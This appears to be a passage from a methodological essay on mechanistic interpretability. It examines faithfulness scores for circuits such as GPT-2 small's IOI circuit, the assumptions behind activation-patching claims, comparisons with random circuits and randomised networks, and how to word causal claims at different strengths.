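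Lin and Liu found substitution in 19 of the 30 papers when they resolved disagreements in the paper's favour, and in 26 when they resolved them against it. It was less common in papers on activation patching (2 of 7 under the stricter rule) than in papers on sparse autoencoders (6 of 6). Lin and Liu suggest that researchers who use patching have learned from published examples of how it can mislead.

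The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. An abstract can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had one is probably the least informative result, though Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust. The 10-paper audit is better evidence on that question. Agreement was also weak on the two most relevant dimensions. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the earlier codes was 0.08 for stated assumptions and 0.25 for substitution.

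Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each, and found that about half could be read as stronger than that evidence. One example is calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit". They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. Their method assigns common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of causal strength, so it measures how a sentence could be read, which may differ from what its author meant.

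Both studies document claims that go beyond the evidence, but neither documents confusion between the two meanings of "faithfulness". Lin and Liu report no author who measured circuit faithfulness and then inferred identification from causal faithfulness, and a search of the wider literature found no explicit examples either. Readers could make this mistake, but replacing an assumption with a score is the better documented problem.

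### What to write down first

An author can rule out arguments that rest only on the word "faithfulness" by stating in one sentence that it means agreement between the circuit's output and the network's under ablation. If the claim also covers intermediate steps, the author should say so, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for faithfulness to those steps.

A paper should report a faithfulness score together with the ablation, metric and prompts used, and the raw results for the circuit, the full network and the empty circuit. It should also state whether any of the scoring prompts were used in the search for the circuit.

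Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors should number their assumptions and justify each one. For every core assumption, they should report a test or a sensitivity analysis, or at least say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu take this practice from econometrics, where someone who claims that a training programme raised wages is expected to say why the people who enrolled are comparable to those who didn't, so that readers can dispute that assumption directly.

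### Three assumptions behind an ablation claim

For claims based on activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions. Any of them can fail while the score stays high.

**Circuit completeness** means the circuit includes every causal pathway behind the behaviour. The usual score can't test this. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is better suited, and the IOI circuit fails it badly for some sets of heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases or make the behaviour more robust, so a test on typical prompts could miss them.

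**Pathway exclusivity** means that the intervention doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when experimenters patch only part of an activation, and a small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a network outputs

Y = r + 2q,

where r copies the input X and q is 0 on every real input. A third unit, p, also copies X, but nothing reads it. An experimenter who doesn't know this suspects that the sum p + q carries the input. They take the value of p + q from a run with X = 1 and insert it into a run with X = 0, leaving the difference p − q unchanged. The sum is now 1 and the difference is 0, so p and q are both 0.5. The output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly what we would expect if p + q carried the input.

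Normally, however, the network uses only r. The patch worked because it gave q a value that q never takes on real inputs. Setting both p and q to 0 in an ordinary run would reveal the mistake, because the output wouldn't change.

**Metric sufficiency** means that the metric reflects the causal property the claim is about. A circuit can match the network's logit difference exactly but give the right name only half the probability the network does. Geng and colleagues also found that the worse of two circuits can get the better score. An author can check this assumption by scoring the same circuit with a second metric and a second ablation, and by measuring how often the circuit gives the network's answer on new prompts.

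Lin and Liu would state the IOI paper's assumptions roughly as follows: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching doesn't activate other pathways, and the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. There is already evidence against the first assumption, completeness. A revised paper could keep the circuit and the score but would have to drop any claim that depends on completeness.

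### Comparing with random circuits

A score is easier to judge next to what chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the network as the reverse. With their tolerance of 0.1, it should win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
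- Independence: once the experimenter knocks out the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the intact network's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed an edge from each path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
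|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The results for the compiled circuits suggest that the tests can identify a correct circuit. The Induction and Docstring circuits, which each passed at least one test, come from toy transformers, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small.

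Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that a circuit differs much from the network, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the network on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half passes. Passing is also weak evidence in general, because a circuit passes unless the data show a problem. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

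The failures on minimality are more informative because they come with effect sizes. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20 per cent of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without reducing the circuit's faithfulness. An edge-by-edge description of either circuit therefore includes many edges that the score doesn't depend on.

Shi and colleagues also designed two more flexible tests. One checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5 per cent significance level, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass. The IOI circuit has 963 edges, about 3 per cent of the network, yet it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's edges. The Greater-Than circuit did equally well, while the Docstring and Induction circuits beat random circuits containing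 up to about 30 per cent of the edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

The other flexible test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the network, and only Docstring failed when they were drawn from the whole network. Oddly, for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the signals on every edge with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the signals in the circuit. This effect disappeared under zero ablation. Mixing signals from two prompts can apparently harm task performance more than a consistent run on the wrong prompt. Shi and colleagues rightly warn against judging a circuit by knockout damage alone.

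Khadka uses similar controls for circuits that a trained search policy finds in GPT-2 small. On seven tasks the policy had not trained on, ablating the circuit reduced the behaviour to roughly zero, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero. For six of the tasks, the circuits also contained nearly all the components that other researchers had named. Khadka presents these checks as evidence that the circuits capture the real mechanism.

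The controls show that the choice of edges matters, but not that it is the only choice that would work. Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits that share only 4 per cent of their edges, and both would probably pass the same controls. Recovering the named components is also weaker evidence than it seems. Khadka's circuits for these tasks had between 480 and 1,175 edges before further training, enough to include most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Finding 7 of 7 known heads would be much stronger evidence if the circuit contained 20 heads than if it contained 120.

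### Comparing with randomised networks

Random circuits show whether a search does better than chance within one network, but not whether it would find an equally good circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many regions at once. The equivalent for a neural network is to randomise its weights and run the whole interpretability method again. If T_obs is the score in the trained network and B is the number of randomised networks, the p-value is

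p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1).

Suppose a circuit scores 0.90, and the same search on 20 randomised networks finds no circuit that scores above 0.70. The p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 networks. If one randomised network had a circuit that scored 0.92, the p-value would be 2/21, or about 0.095.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results only for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the word embeddings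 and remained after passing through random layers.

The test needs care with circuits because a randomised network can't do the IOI task, so its logit difference will be close to zero with or without ablation. The normalised ratio then has a denominator close to zero and can take almost any value. KL divergence, or the raw gap between circuit and network, avoids the division, but neither is comparable across networks if the randomised ones' outputs barely change with the prompt. Randomising less may be more useful, for example by resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each control tests something different, so the author should say which one they used. Some controls need only one run of the network, but repeating a slow search such as ACDC on 20 networks takes 20 times as long as running it once.

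Neither kind of control is specific enough to support a claim about what a component represents. *What Would Falsify It?* proposes pairing each inference with a matched null, an intervention at the same place and by the same procedure but on something unrelated to the claim. If a head is supposed to carry the identity of the repeated name, the experimenter could also make a change of equal size in an unrelated direction. If both changes move the output equally, the result is little evidence that the head carries the name's identity.

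### Searching for rivals and reporting what survives

None of these controls replaces a search for other circuits that pass. At a minimum, the author should repeat the search with new prompts, a different order of edges and another method, since each can change the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research on IOI in which different combinations of method and metric found different sets of heads, and none recovered the whole known circuit. A direct search that penalises edges in the first circuit is more demanding, so failing to find another passing circuit is more informative.

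If several circuits survive, the author should report all of them. For a large set, the author can list the edges that every circuit contains and those that only some contain. The author can also name an intervention for which the circuits predict different results, so that the next experimenter knows what to try. The report should also state the limits of the search as assumptions. If the author compared only three candidates, or only circuits made of attention heads, then "the best circuit" means the best of those.

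How far to narrow the set depends on the use. For example, Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a model's knowledge requires identifying individual elements, but steering its behaviour may only require identifying a group of related ones.

### One claim at three strengths

The IOI result can support several sentences that sound similar and need very different evidence.

| Strength | Wording | Evidence needed |
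|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the output | "With the other heads replaced by their averages over three-name sentences and all MLPs left running, these 26 heads keep 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI sentences." | Raw scores for the circuit, the network and the empty circuit; the average gap per prompt; new prompts; random circuits of the same size |
| Contributes causally | "As a group, these 26 heads contribute to GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on IOI sentences." | A fall in the logit difference when only the circuit is ablated; a smaller fall for random circuits of the same size; similar results with other replacement values; a check for dormant pathways |
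| Is the only mechanism | "These 26 heads are the only mechanism by which GPT-2 small chooses the right name on IOI sentences." | All of the above; a stated class of possible mechanisms; agreement with the network under every knockout tried; a thorough search for rivals that finds none; interventions on the remaining heads that leave the choice unchanged |

The first sentence is well supported, but it describes an average, and the circuit's error is larger on many individual input sentences. The first sentence also doesn't use the word "mechanism".

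The second sentence also has good evidence behind it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size, although the odd result with corrupted prompts is a reason to repeat the comparison with other replacements. The words "as a group" are necessary because backup heads can take over from individual heads, so the group result may not hold for each head.

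An author might go further and claim that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" on a particular sentence because of these heads. Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual claim, which needs a model of what stays fixed and stronger evidence than an average effect. That requirement is easier to meet here than they suggest, because an experimenter can rerun the same sentence with the heads ablated and see whether the answer changes. The experimenter still has to choose the replacement value and decide whether to let backup heads respond. Claims about concepts such as honesty are harder to support, because researchers first have to establish which activations correspond to the concept.

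The backup heads, the failed completeness test and the rival circuits are all evidence against the third sentence, at least if a difference in components is enough to make two mechanisms different. Someone who thinks the different circuits carry out one computation could claim instead that GPT-2 small has only one algorithm for the task. Supporting that claim would require interchange interventions on the algorithm's steps, and a higher faithfulness score for the 26 heads wouldn't support it.

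### Exploratory work and better methods

One objection is that exploratory research needs none of this, because a researcher looking for interesting heads would waste time by running 20 randomised networks for every idea. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Lin and Liu apply their requirements only to papers that use causal language. Both exemptions seem right, but they depend on how a paper words its claims. With almost no extra work, an exploratory paper can report that a circuit reproduces the output under a named ablation and suggest that it may be the mechanism. If the abstract presents the circuit as the mechanism, readers will treat the hypothesis as a result.

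Lin and Liu also consider the risk that sections on assumptions would become boilerplate. A sentence such as "we assume that the circuit is complete" does little good unless the authors also say what would count against the assumption. Reviewers could ask for that instead of checking whether the section exists.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a method needs these guarantees even if it works in one setting, because success there often fails to carry over to another. They give the example of edits to a model that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. A working edit is good evidence about the prompts on which it was tested. To expect it to work on other prompts, we need a reason to think that it acts on something they share with the tested ones.

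The most serious objection is that these failures belong to particular methods, and better methods will remove them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. That is a fair point about past improvements, but it doesn't show that future methods will need separate controls.

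For circuits, the answer depends on what improves. A faster or more accurate search for high-scoring circuits won't distinguish between {A} and {B} in the two-pathway network, because both scores are already perfect. Geng and colleagues similarly point out that a better search can't help if the score ranks the worse circuit higher. A method that also intervenes on components outside the proposed circuit would reveal that the network uses both pathways. Such a method could make some of the checks above unnecessary by building them into the search, but researchers would still have to report which interventions they tried.
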